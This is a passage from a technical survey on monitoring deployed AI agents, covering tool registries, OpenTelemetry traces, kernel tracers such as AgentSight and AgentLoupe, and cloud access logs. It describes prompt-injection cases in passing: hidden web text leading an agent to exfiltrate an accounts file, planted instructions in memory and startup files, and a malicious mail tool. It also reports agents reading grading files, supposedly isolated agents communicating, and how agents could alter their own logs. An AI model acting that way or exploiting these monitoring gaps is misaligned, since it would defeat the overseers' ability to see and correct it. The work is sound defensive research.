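The registry doesn't store tool definitions. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains one, so neither registry study could detect a tool that gained a new input or a new instruction to the model. *MCPEvol-Bench* compared the tools themselves and found that more than half had changed or disappeared. It also found that the share of remote servers that were still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

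None of these three studies measures how often a remote server's code changes behind an unchanged description. Chen and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, having repeatedly compared tools' replies with earlier ones. One tool's score for difference from its original replies rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while its version number stayed the same. The researchers counted seven tools as changed and had to exclude three others, including one that was working as before because the change was on the researchers' own machine.

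Checking only the tools that changed most in the past works poorly, though it would save money. In Bharti's data, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole registry periodically.

### Parts acquired during a run

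Memory notes, downloaded skills and child agents may appear after the company has taken its inventory. The first difficulty is knowing what the agent had when it started. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard format for describing a harness, including a copy or hash of the settings in force at the start of each run. The paper applies the format to a hypothetical Claude Code set-up and notes that the harness doesn't produce this copy or hash by itself, so someone would have to add it.

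A program's description of its own settings is also weak evidence. If the agent can switch off an approval step, it may be able to leave that change out of the description. The proposal is therefore to record each change where it takes effect and compare the record with independently observed settings. Numbering the entries would reveal any that were missing.

The company can read every note in the invoice agent's memory store. To explain last Tuesday's payment draft, however, it would need to know which notes the harness had given the model that day.

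A downloaded skill is a set of files, which the company can read if the agent works on the company's own machine. If the agent works in a temporary environment run by the provider, the files may disappear when the session ends, and the company can then see only what someone saved.

Child agents are harder to follow when they run elsewhere. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how a child in a separate runtime leaves a record of activity that isn't connected to the parent's. Queues and vendor-managed systems can also break the connection. The paper proposes giving every delegated task an identifier that refers to the task it came from, so that tracing tools could connect the records. If the invoice agent passed work to a child in another company's system without such an identifier, the invoice company might have a record of only the request it sent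 and the answer it received.

The problem grows with each further delegation. If the child agent in Campbell's example of approved changes delegated to a child of its own, that second agent could end up holding the credential for the forbidden copy of the data, and nobody who approved the original permissions would have examined it. Separation between agents also needs checking, because the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in a July OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

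Agents can also leave things behind. Campbell lists access keys, data stores, scheduled jobs, databases and search indexes that an agent might create for good reasons and that never enter the company's inventory. The cloud company would be able to see many of these, since it charges for them. The finance department may notice a forgotten database as an unexplained charge on the monthly bill before the security team finds it.

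### What outsiders can learn

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, on subjects such as its models, tools, memory, monitoring and safety tests. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields about safety (56%). There were published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30.

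The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. An empty field means the researchers found no public information, but a paying customer might still be able to get those details. The completed fields describe the product as its developer documented it, which can differ from what a particular customer is running today.

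Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so direct visibility of the model is concentrated in very few companies. The invoice company can know only what it is told about the model.

Open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from publicly available information, can add a little. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using it to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They identified 12 kinds of trace and rated how feasible and how valuable each would be to collect. Five of these traces could also reveal something about an agent's configuration.

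| Trace | Feasibility | Value | What it might reveal about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users have published | High | High | Part of the system prompt |
| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium | A list of tools, or a credential |
| Purchasing records and regulatory filings | High | Medium | The name of the model provider |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High | That an agent is running |
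| Unexpected connections or copies elsewhere | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High | A child agent in another cloud |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed case of lost control. The paper is also too optimistic about network traffic. It says outsiders can monitor traffic without privileged access, but a member of the public can't watch the invoice company's connections, and the paper also says the organisations able to see such traces are cloud companies and providers of model interfaces.

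Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot see many of the most informative records, such as model telemetry and internal logs. They also expect outsiders to see less as agents move from cloud services to privately owned machines. None of the traces in the table would reliably show whether the mail rule was on.

### Buying visibility

Campbell argues that customers can't assume they will be able to observe an agent and have to secure that ability when they buy it. If the purchase contract doesn't require versioned manifests and telemetry, the customer will have nothing to compare the running agent with. Campbell calls purchasing the control with the most leverage, because everyone who later supervises the agent depends on what the buyer obtained.

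Buyers' lawyers have begun to treat some of this as negotiable. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) lists dependency management, service levels, AI governance and exit planning among the points to settle with a firm that builds an agent. Dutta and Moharir suggest using their bill of materials at the same stage to ask what an agent can access, remember and change.

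Vendors have reasons to refuse. Rao and colleagues report concerns about trade secrets, legal exposure, privacy and competition. The strength of these reasons depends on what the customer requests. Trade secrecy justifies withholding a model's internals or the design of a routing system, but it hardly justifies concealing that a model or tool has changed, because a dated notice or a new hash reveals very little about the contents. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold other customers' conversations, but a weak one to withhold a record of the customer's own requests. A vendor could also fairly object that a notice for every server adjustment would be expensive and that few customers would read it. An agreed list of changes that require notice would meet most of that objection.

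Contracts have limits that Campbell's argument leaves out. A promise to report faults promptly would have done little for Anthropic's customers in mid-August 2025, because Anthropic didn't yet know about the faults. A dishonest supplier, such as the publisher of postmark-mcp, could sign a contract and break it. A small company buying a standard service may have no chance to negotiate, and even a well-drafted clause usually raises the customer's visibility only from "none" to "told". To get direct visibility, the customer also needs a technical means of inspection, such as a copy of the tool's code or signed evidence of what is running.

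Campbell offers no data on whether buyers with such clauses detect more drift, so the claim about leverage is untested. Changes to shared infrastructure might achieve more. Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry store each version of a tool's definition, publish the differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to another host. These changes would help every customer, including those too small to bargain.

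Kraishan also suggests that an application record a server's host and a package's hash when it first uses them, then alert the user if either changes. This needs no one's permission, so the invoice company could do it for its mail tool immediately, but it would not detect new code on the same remote server. To learn about that code, the company would need the operator's agreement, and it would need the email logs to check whether the operator had kept to it.

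## Telemetry from the agent and its host

Email logs come from another company's system. The invoice company can also collect its own records, called telemetry, from the agent's software and the machine it runs on.

Telemetry records what happened, such as the agent searching the ledger at 10:02 and drafting a payment at 10:03, while an inventory lists what is installed, whether or not it has been used. A mail tool the agent hasn't called for months belongs in the inventory but leaves no activity to record. A script the agent wrote and ran this morning may appear in the telemetry but be missing from the inventory. Comparing an agent with its manifest requires an inventory, but most monitoring products produce traces, so it matters how much of an inventory one can recover from a trace.

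### What an application trace contains

A trace is the record of one run, divided into spans. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a span as one timed step of a trace, such as a model call or a tool call. The harness, or a library inside it, writes the spans as the agent works. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run produced from tens to a few hundred spans, and one run of a database assistant produced 64.

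OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the fields in a span so that different monitoring products can read the same trace. It calls these agreed names semantic conventions. The conventions for generative AI include one kind of span for a model call, one for creating an agent, one for running an agent and one for executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields by how strongly it asks software to fill them in. For a span that covers an agent's run, the fields most relevant to configuration are:

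| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, model provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent's name and version, requested model, data source |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, token counts, server address |
| Opt-in | System prompt, tool definitions, messages to and from the model |

The field for the model that answered is useful because the requested name may be an alias. If DeepSeek's interface returned an exact version each time, a customer could see from the traces when the alias moved to a new release. But the provider supplies the value, and a name can't reveal a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests in August 2025, which affected how a model was served rather than its name. The provider field is a best guess, since OpenTelemetry notes that many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the tracing software may record the wrong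 company.

The system prompt and the tool definitions, the two fields that would help most with drift, are opt-in. The conventions recommend against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. None of the fields for an agent's run covers the permissions of its credentials or the guardrails in force.

These levels may still change. In June 2026, release 1.42.0 moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository, according to *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from the monitoring company Datadog. Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention a stable version either.

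Existing software can also lag behind the conventions. Tracing libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier should, under the conventions, keep writing the old format unless a user switches them over. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the field for tool definitions was introduced in version 1.38. A company with an older library could therefore believe it follows the conventions even though its traces have no standard field for the list of tools.

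### A trace of the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent handles an ordinary invoice and its harness records the default fields. The trace might look like this:

| Span | Operation | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run agent | Invoice agent, version 7 | System prompt, guardrails in force |
| 2 | Call model | Model names, token counts | Tools offered to the model |
| 3 | Execute tool | Read invoices, 0.2 seconds | Files that the tool's code opened |
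| 4 | Call model | Model names, token counts | Memory notes in the text |
| 5 | Execute tool | Search the ledger, 0.3 seconds | What else the credential permits |
| 6 | Call model | Model names, token counts | Why the model chose this order |
| 7 | Execute tool | Draft payments, 0.3 seconds | Whether it could have released the payment |
| 8 | Call model | Model names, token counts | Text of the final answer |

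The mail tool doesn't appear in the trace because the agent had no reason to send mail. The trace could look the same if the company had removed the mail tool the day before, or if somebody had added a fifth tool that the model didn't call. Reading a thousand such traces wouldn't fix this, because each one lists only the tools that the agent used.

Token counts can give weak evidence of a new tool. Tool definitions are part of the text that the model receives, so a new tool adds some tokens to the first model call of every run. A sudden increase of 300 tokens in every first call might mean a new tool, but a longer system prompt or an extra memory note would have the same effect.

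Turning on the opt-in fields helps much more. The record of each model call would then include the tools available to the agent, and a simple program could compare that list with the manifest. The fifth tool would appear the first time the agent ran, even if the agent never called it. The list would still contain only descriptions of the tools, so it would not show a change to the code behind the mail tool.

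Some tracing software adds spans for guardrail decisions, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* does. Such a span shows that the mail rule was on when it allowed or blocked a message. On a day without mail, the software records no such span, whether or not the rule is on.

According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), OpenTelemetry's spans also don't capture how fresh a memory record is, although a stale record that an agent reads at step 3 may not cause a failure until step 18. Someone investigating that failure would need to know which records the agent had read and when they were written.

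### Tracing from the operating system

An application trace contains what the harness records. If a tool starts another program, the harness may record the tool call but nothing about the program. Another kind of tracer runs in the operating system, which every program on the machine has to go through to open a file, start another program or use the network.

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a tracer of this kind for AI agents on Linux. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each program before running it. AgentSight works in four steps.

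1. **Reading the model traffic.** The harness encrypts its messages to the model provider. AgentSight attaches a probe to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, so it copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. The agent's own code stays the same.
2. **Recording events.** A second probe records when a process starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
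3. **Linking the two.** AgentSight uses three clues to connect a model's reply with later events. The first is ancestry: the process that acted descends from the agent. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. The third is matching arguments, such as a file name that occurs both in the reply and in the event.
4. **Interpreting the result.** A second language model reads the linked trace and reports anything suspicious, with a confidence score.

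For example, suppose the invoice agent's model replies with a command to open a supplier's order, and 200 milliseconds later a child process opens a file with that name. AgentSight links the file to the reply because all three clues match.

Zheng and colleagues go too far in saying that these clues together "definitively establish" cause and effect, because two similar commands can run within half a second of each other and a file name can recur by chance. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tests a more cautious rule, which links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. When several processes fitted, the program correctly made no link. But when the researchers removed the real process from the records and left a similar one, the program could link the command to the wrong process, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent.

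#### What AgentSight costs and what it found

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, each task three times with tracing and three times without.

| Task | Without tracing | With tracing | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

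The average overhead is 2.9%. The figures for individual tasks are rough because there were only three runs and the agent may take a different route each time.

In the first of three case studies, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where hidden text led it to read a system file listing user accounts and send the file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the first page request to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model classified the run as an attack because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

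The second case was a research agent that kept repeating a failed web search with the same mistake. In the third, six coding agents worked on one repository and sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files. AgentSight produced 3,153 merged events for that team.

All three are demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues don't report what share of attacks AgentSight would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary work. The last step is the most likely to cause errors, since the second model reads text that an attacker may have written. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that judges the trace.

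### Following an action after the agent has stopped

AgentSight's links depend on the agent's process tree and a window of half a second. But an agent can write a file that affects an unrelated process much later. In an example from *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent follows an attacker's request to set up a scheduled job. An hour later, the machine's scheduler starts the job, which connects to the attacker. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and by then the agent may have exited.

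AgentLoupe, which they presented in autumn 2026, handles this by attaching labels. Each new prompt to the model receives a number, which the tracer assigns to the part of the program that sent it. From there, the label spreads by fixed rules:

- A child process inherits its parent's label.
- When a labelled process writes a file, the file takes the label.
- When another process opens or runs that file, the process takes the label.
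- Network connections between processes pass labels on in a similar way.

When the scheduler opens the job file an hour later, it picks up the label of the prompt that created the file, so its link to that prompt no longer depends on timing or matching names.

Labels that spread this easily could soon cover the whole machine. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and separately records its connection to the old one. It also blocks certain transfers between sessions but still logs them.

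Bao and colleagues measured the slowdown over five runs of each task, again with Claude Code, and ran AgentSight on the same machine.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the figures for each task differ by a factor of up to four. With label-spreading switched off, compiling the code under AgentLoupe was 0.1% faster than compiling it with no tracer, so differences of a percent or so are probably noise. Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading the labels.

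In the scheduled-job case, AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to connect the later network activity to the original request. In a second case, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read when they start. A later session read the file and ran the planted command in response to an ordinary question. AgentLoupe used 126 entries to link the two sessions through the file. The planted note about bank details in the invoice agent's memory is similar, and the company could use this kind of link to find which supplier's document the note came from.

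AgentLoupe therefore improves on AgentSight where an effect is delayed or passes through a file. The evidence is two cases that AgentSight would have missed, judging by its design. Bao and colleagues list a side-by-side test on such cases as future work. They also haven't measured how often a label fails to spread when it should, or how often it spreads to something unrelated, which would attribute other people's activity to the agent.

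### How much application traces miss

Bühler and colleagues come closest to measuring the difference between what is in an agent's own log and what happens on the machine. Their program, AgentSpy, runs an agent in a disposable virtual machine and records the system calls (requests to the operating system) and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts.

In one run, an agent checked a bibliography for invented references. Its log listed one action as a short program that looked up seven titles in a reference database. The system record showed that this action made 35 connections to the database. A reader of the log could at least have guessed at these connections from the program's text. But when the agent runs a script from a file, the log records only the command, not which files the script reads or which hosts it contacts.

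The researchers then ran 77 tasks three times each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found:

| Behaviour | Share of these tasks |
|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 18% |
| No use of the guidance supplied for the task | 17% |
| Reading the files used for grading | 7% |

These percentages measure what tests of the final result miss. Someone reading the agent's log might have found some of the same behaviour, so they can't be used as an estimate of what a trace misses. No study covered here reports the share of an agent's activity that application traces omit in ordinary use. That share would vary a great deal between agents. It might be small for an agent that only calls documented web services, but for a coding agent with a shell, most file and network activity could be missing from the log.

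AgentSpy also applies fixed rules to the system record, such as a ban on reading private keys. The rules flagged four of five categories of attack. They raised no false alarms in 50 runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. AgentSight and AgentLoupe have no comparable figure.

A system-level record can also miss activity. Wong and Chen's portable version, which works on Windows, macOS and Linux, takes snapshots at intervals instead of recording every event. In their Linux test, it could miss a process that started and finished between two snapshots.

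| How long the process ran | Time between snapshots | Times detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

The results roughly follow the ratio of a process's run time to the interval between snapshots. A process that runs for 263 milliseconds has about a 53% chance of being alive at a snapshot, and the program caught 43% of such processes.

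Taking snapshots also made the test programs 62% to 409% slower. These figures aren't comparable with AgentSight's 2.9%, because Wong and Chen's programs only handled files and started processes, whereas AgentSight was tested on Claude Code, which spends much of its time waiting for the model. The 409% figure also came from a job that took less than a tenth of a second without tracing.

### How far the operating-system boundary reaches

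Zheng and colleagues describe AgentSight's monitoring as comprehensive, meaning that it catches everything a program does on the machine, from starting a process to reading a file. This is close to true on a machine that the observer controls, but AgentSight follows only the agent's descendant processes, a gap that AgentLoupe addresses, and it records only selected system calls.

The claim fails for anything that happens on another machine. Wong and Chen explain that local records can show that an agent called a hosted model or a remote tool server, but not what ran there. The table applies this to the invoice agent, assuming that the harness runs on the company's own machine.

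| Component | Default application trace | Operating-system trace with model traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Name | Name, full requests and replies |
| System prompt | Absent | Full text |
| Local tool, when called | Name and duration | Files, processes and connections |
| Tool on offer but never called | Absent | Usually its description |
| Remote mail tool's code | Absent | Only the connection to the server |
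| Memory notes | Absent | Those that the model received |
| Accounting credential's permissions | Absent | Absent |
| Mail rule | Its decisions, if the harness records them | Absent, unless it runs as a visible process or file |

The fourth row shows an advantage of reading the model traffic. The harness normally sends the tool descriptions with each request, so a tracer that reads the request gets a list of tools even if nobody turned on OpenTelemetry's opt-in field. The list may be incomplete, because some harnesses, including the one for the coding agent Takashita inventoried, don't show the model every tool at the start.

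The malicious postmark-mcp package ran on users' own machines, where a tracer could have watched it. But it made its hidden copies by adding a recipient to messages the tool was already sending, so the tool may well have connected to the same mail service as before. *Tether* (2026), which describes another system-level monitor, notes that system calls for network use reveal only a numerical address. The web address, headers and contents of a request have to come from a proxy, a program that relays the traffic and can read it. To find the extra recipient on the machine itself, a user would have needed the contents of the mail request, which a tracer set up to read only model traffic wouldn't have captured.

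If the provider runs the harness, the customer can't install a tracer in the kernel, and the records it receives can be limited. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that developers on one hosting platform, Agentverse, had to keep requesting a log that held only recent entries. The platform offered no searchable history and no tracing in OpenTelemetry's format.

When work passes between agents, its record is also split among them. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so tracing a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. According to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), OpenTelemetry's spans don't by default link a developer's sessions with different coding agents.

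### Sampling and retention

Storing every trace costs money, so many companies keep only a sample. Sampling makes rare actions much harder to detect than lasting changes in configuration. Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and the company keeps 1% of traces at random. If the agent sends one improper email, there is a 1% chance that the company keeps the trace. But if the provider replaces the model before the day's first invoice, and its replies include the new model's name, that name appears in all 200 of the day's traces. The chance that the company keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

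Which traces a company can choose to keep also depends on when it chooses. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that software should supply at the start of a span because a sampling decision may need them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these fields indicates what the agent will do. A company that wants to keep every run in which the agent sent mail must therefore hold the traces of all runs until they end, and only then decide which to keep.

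Detailed system records fill storage quickly. Wong and Chen's longest test produced 12.4 MiB in 6.7 seconds, or about 6.5 GiB an hour at that rate. A real agent would produce less while it waited for its model to respond.

How long a company keeps traces limits how far back anyone can look. Suppose the mail tool changed on 1 March, somebody became suspicious on 20 June, and the company deletes traces after 90 days. The oldest remaining trace dates from 22 March, so the company has no traces from before the change to compare with later ones. A short record of the configuration at each run, such as the version numbers and a hash of the tool list, would take up so little space that the company could keep it for years.

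### Privacy

The fullest traces are also the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data and that system prompts may contain sensitive information. For the invoice agent, the messages would include suppliers' bank details and staff names. Wong and Chen note that a full recording can include prompts, source code, secrets and file contents. Some of their program's integrations with agent frameworks omit this content by default.

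Privacy is a good reason to leave messages out of a trace, but tool definitions seldom contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's stated reason for omitting the definitions is their size. The company could therefore record the tool list once per session, store only its hash on later spans, and keep message recording off. This would capture most of the inventory and very little personal data.

A tracer that reads decrypted model traffic makes this separation harder because it copies the whole request before anyone can choose what to keep. The company would need to remove the sensitive parts before storing the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a central store of traces also concentrates power in whoever can read it, because the traces show how users, agents and actions are connected. It recommends deciding on access, retention and redaction when designing the trace.

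### Who can alter the records

The harness writes the application trace, so anyone who can change the harness, possibly including the agent, can change what the trace contains. Bühler and colleagues note that an agent's own log is evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates.

Operating-system tracing removes that dependence as long as the agent can't control the tracer. Zheng and colleagues call the boundary "tamper-proof", but this assumes that neither the agent nor anyone who has taken it over has administrator rights on the machine, since an administrator can stop the tracer or edit its files. Promptly sending records to a separate machine, where the agent's account can add entries but not change them, protects the records that have already arrived.

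Hashes alone don't solve this. Wong and Chen's program stores a file of hashes that can reveal later edits to the records. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect against an attacker if the hashes are stored with the records, because anyone who can rewrite the records can also rewrite the hashes.

Records can also be wrong without any tampering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that asks a service to create a ticket. The service creates it, but the agent's program crashes before recording the result, so the log contains the request but no outcome. If the same thing happened while the invoice agent was drafting a payment, someone reading the trace might conclude the draft had failed and order a second one.

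A complete absence of records is ambiguous in the same way. OpenTelemetry pointed out in a November 2026 blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the tracer sends a regular test signal, the company can tell which is the case, because the signal disappears when reporting stops. The signal can't recover the missing entries, so the company would have to check the accounting system's own log to find out whether the invoice agent drafted a payment during the gap.

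## Access logs kept by the systems the agent uses

An access log is a system's record of the requests it receives, including which identity made each request, what it asked for, when, and the result. The accounting system writes an entry when the invoice agent drafts a payment, and the mail provider writes one when the agent sends a message. These entries remain if the agent's harness crashes or someone edits its traces. They can also cover requests that never appear in the traces, such as a query from a script, because every request for ledger data has to reach the ledger. Anyone relying on these entries has to trust the system's operator rather than the agent.

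### One entry

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud platform, has a logging service called CloudTrail. Suppose the invoice company keeps its ledger in an AWS database. The ledger tool queries the database through a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. One search might produce this entry:

| Part of the entry | Invented value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
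| Identity | Role "invoice-agent" | AWS, which checked the credential |
| Session name | "run-4817" | The program that started the session |
| Delegated user | "clerk-12" | The program, or the company's login system |
| Action | Run a query | The request |
| Resource | Ledger database | The request |
| Time | 3 March, 10:02:14 | AWS |
| Result | Success | AWS |

The third column affects how strong each value is as evidence. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the session name is whatever the caller supplied when it took on the role. An optional field, the source identity, can carry the original user's name into later sessions, but AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* warns that AWS doesn't control its value. The entry is therefore strong evidence that somebody holding the role's credential ran a query at 10:02, and weaker evidence that the query was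 for clerk 12.

Some entries contain more. AWS's published sample entry for a call to one of the tool servers it runs includes an exact copy of the request's parameters, the reply and a session identifier. But no entry lists what else the role would have allowed.

### What the log contains by default

AWS CloudTrail separates management events, which change how an account is set up, from data events, which use the resources in it. By default, it logs only management events (AWS, *Logging management events*). Customers have to turn on logging for data events and pay for it (AWS, *Logging data events*).

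| Event | Kind | In the log by default? |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator attaches a wider policy to the agent's role | Management | Yes |
| Somebody sets up a new log | Management | Yes |
| The agent queries the ledger through AWS's data interface | Data | No |
| The agent opens an invoice in file storage | Data | No |

The default log is therefore better evidence of changes to the agent's permissions than of the agent's activity. A default application trace records tool calls but not permissions, so the two complement each other.

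AWS lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events. If the invoice agent makes ten requests for each of 200 invoices a day, it generates 60,000 events a month, which would cost about six cents plus storage. Cost is a poor reason to leave data event logging off for this agent, though a service with ten billion events a month would pay $10,000.

AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delivery time of about five minutes for log entries, which AWS doesn't guarantee. An agent can take many actions in that time, so the log is more useful for investigating a bad payment than for stopping one. The free history covers only management events from the past 90 days, so a company that wants a longer history or other types of events has to set up its own store.

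### Comparing granted permissions with used ones

AWS also produces a report showing when a role last tried to use each service it has permission for and, for some services, each action. According to AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM*, the report shows "Not accessed in the tracking period" if there was no attempt. New activity appears within four hours, and the record for services normally goes back at least 400 days, which is long enough to include a job that runs once a year.

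The report has several gaps, which AWS documents:

- It counts denied attempts, so a recent date doesn't prove that the role got access.
- It lists individual actions only for management events. For the ledger, the company would learn that the role used the database service yesterday, but not what it did there.
- It doesn't track PassRole, a permission to hand a role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions.
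- It considers only policies attached to the identity. If a storage folder has its own policy letting the agent in, the report omits that access. If a separate limit blocks one of the role's permissions, the report ignores the limit.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives PassRole as an example of a permission that an attacker can use to acquire broader ones.

Their study is also one of the better recent measurements of excess permissions, although it covers ordinary cloud programs rather than AI agents. They analysed the code of 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on request, and found that developers had granted 47.7% of the applications more permissions than the code needed. The median was nine permissions granted and one needed. The averages are much higher because a single wildcard, such as "every action in the storage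 service", counts as a hundred permissions or more. When the researchers cut several applications down to the minimum permissions and ran them again, they attributed only one new failure to the cut.

"Needed" here means that the code contains a call requiring the permission, whether or not the call ever runs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that methods based on logs miss code that nothing has triggered yet. Reading the code helps less with an AI agent, because the model's output determines what gets called. AWS notes in a post on agent security that such analysis shows which tools are available but not which ones the agent will use.

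There are examples of agents with permissions they don't need, but few measurements. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The paper also cites a vendor's finding that cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. It seems likely that deployed agents also hold many unused permissions, but none of these studies measures how many.

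The granted permissions also change over time. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) describes a program's identity that has read-only access today but has previously cycled through full ownership. Parisel argues that an audit should rate it by the highest level in the cycle, and found recurring patterns of this general type in one large organisation's Microsoft Azure account. If an administrator widens the invoice agent's role at the end of every quarter and narrows it afterwards, a comparison made in February would miss the wider permissions.

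### What 3,000 quiet runs show

Suppose the accounting credential allows the agent to release payments, the agent has a tool that can do it, and a complete log shows no release in 3,000 runs. As with the thousand runs without outside email, this puts an upper bound only on how often the agent does it. If the runs are independent and comparable, and the agent releases a payment with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no release is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.1% per run.

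At 200 invoices a day, the agent gets through 3,000 runs in 15 days. At a rate of 0.1%, the highest the bound allows, the next 3,000 runs would include three releases on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Somebody who started out treating every possible rate as equally likely should put that chance at about 50%, and in either case the agent can still release a payment on its next run.

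The assumptions may also fail. Fifteen days of invoices may not include a month-end, when the work is different. A single event, such as an outage in the drafting tool, can affect many runs on the same day. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found in simulations that agents sometimes switch to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure, even when a weaker one would be enough. If the agent releases payments only on days when the drafting tool is down, the company has 15 independent observations rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 18% per day.

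An unused permission is still a good candidate for removal. Revoking the agent's permission to release payments immediately reduces what the agent can do, and the worst outcome is usually that a legitimate job fails and someone has to restore the permission.

### Why an entry may be missing

The calculation also assumes that every release would have left an entry. An absence can have several causes, and each requires a different check.

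| Why there is no entry | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made no attempt | No invoice called for an email | The agent's own trace |
| Something blocked the request earlier | The mail rule stopped the message before it reached the mail provider | The harness's record of blocked calls |
| The system doesn't log that kind of event | Data events are off, so ledger queries leave no entry | The logging settings, and a test request |
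| The entry is late | The agent sent the request two minutes ago | Look again later |
| The request used another identity | The mail tool sent the message from its operator's account | The operator's log |

A test request can check whether an access log is working, just as a test signal can check a tracer. If an employee makes a harmless ledger query and no entry appears within an hour, the company can learn very little about the agent from missing entries.

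If the mail rule stopped forty messages to an unknown address last night, the mail provider's log would show none of them. Even though the attempts did no damage, the company would want to know about them and about how much depends on that one rule.

### Whose action was it?

If three agents share one accounting credential, the log shows a single identity drafting payments. The company can't tell which agent drafted a particular payment unless it can match the log entry with the agents' traces. Sharing also prevents the last-use report from showing which agents use a permission. If one agent used a permission yesterday, the report marks it as used, even if the other two have never needed it.

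The same problem arises when a person lends an agent their own role. AWS's managed tool servers mark the requests they pass on, so the log shows the person's role and the server's name. But according to AWS, if the agent runs the same command from a shell, the request goes straight to the service without the mark. The log entry then looks much like one for a command the person typed. A system may also log the wrong caller when a tool server reuses a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this reuse is common.

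Giving each agent its own role takes little effort and solves most of the problem of telling agents apart in the log. Child agents are harder to distinguish because an inline child uses its parent's credentials, so its requests look like the parent's. If the harness starts a separate session for each child, with its own session name, an investigator can tell their requests apart. AWS's source identity field persists when one role assumes another, so the investigator can trace a child's request back to the user who started the job. The field holds only that original identity, so identifying the agents that passed the work along requires joining the log entries from each session.

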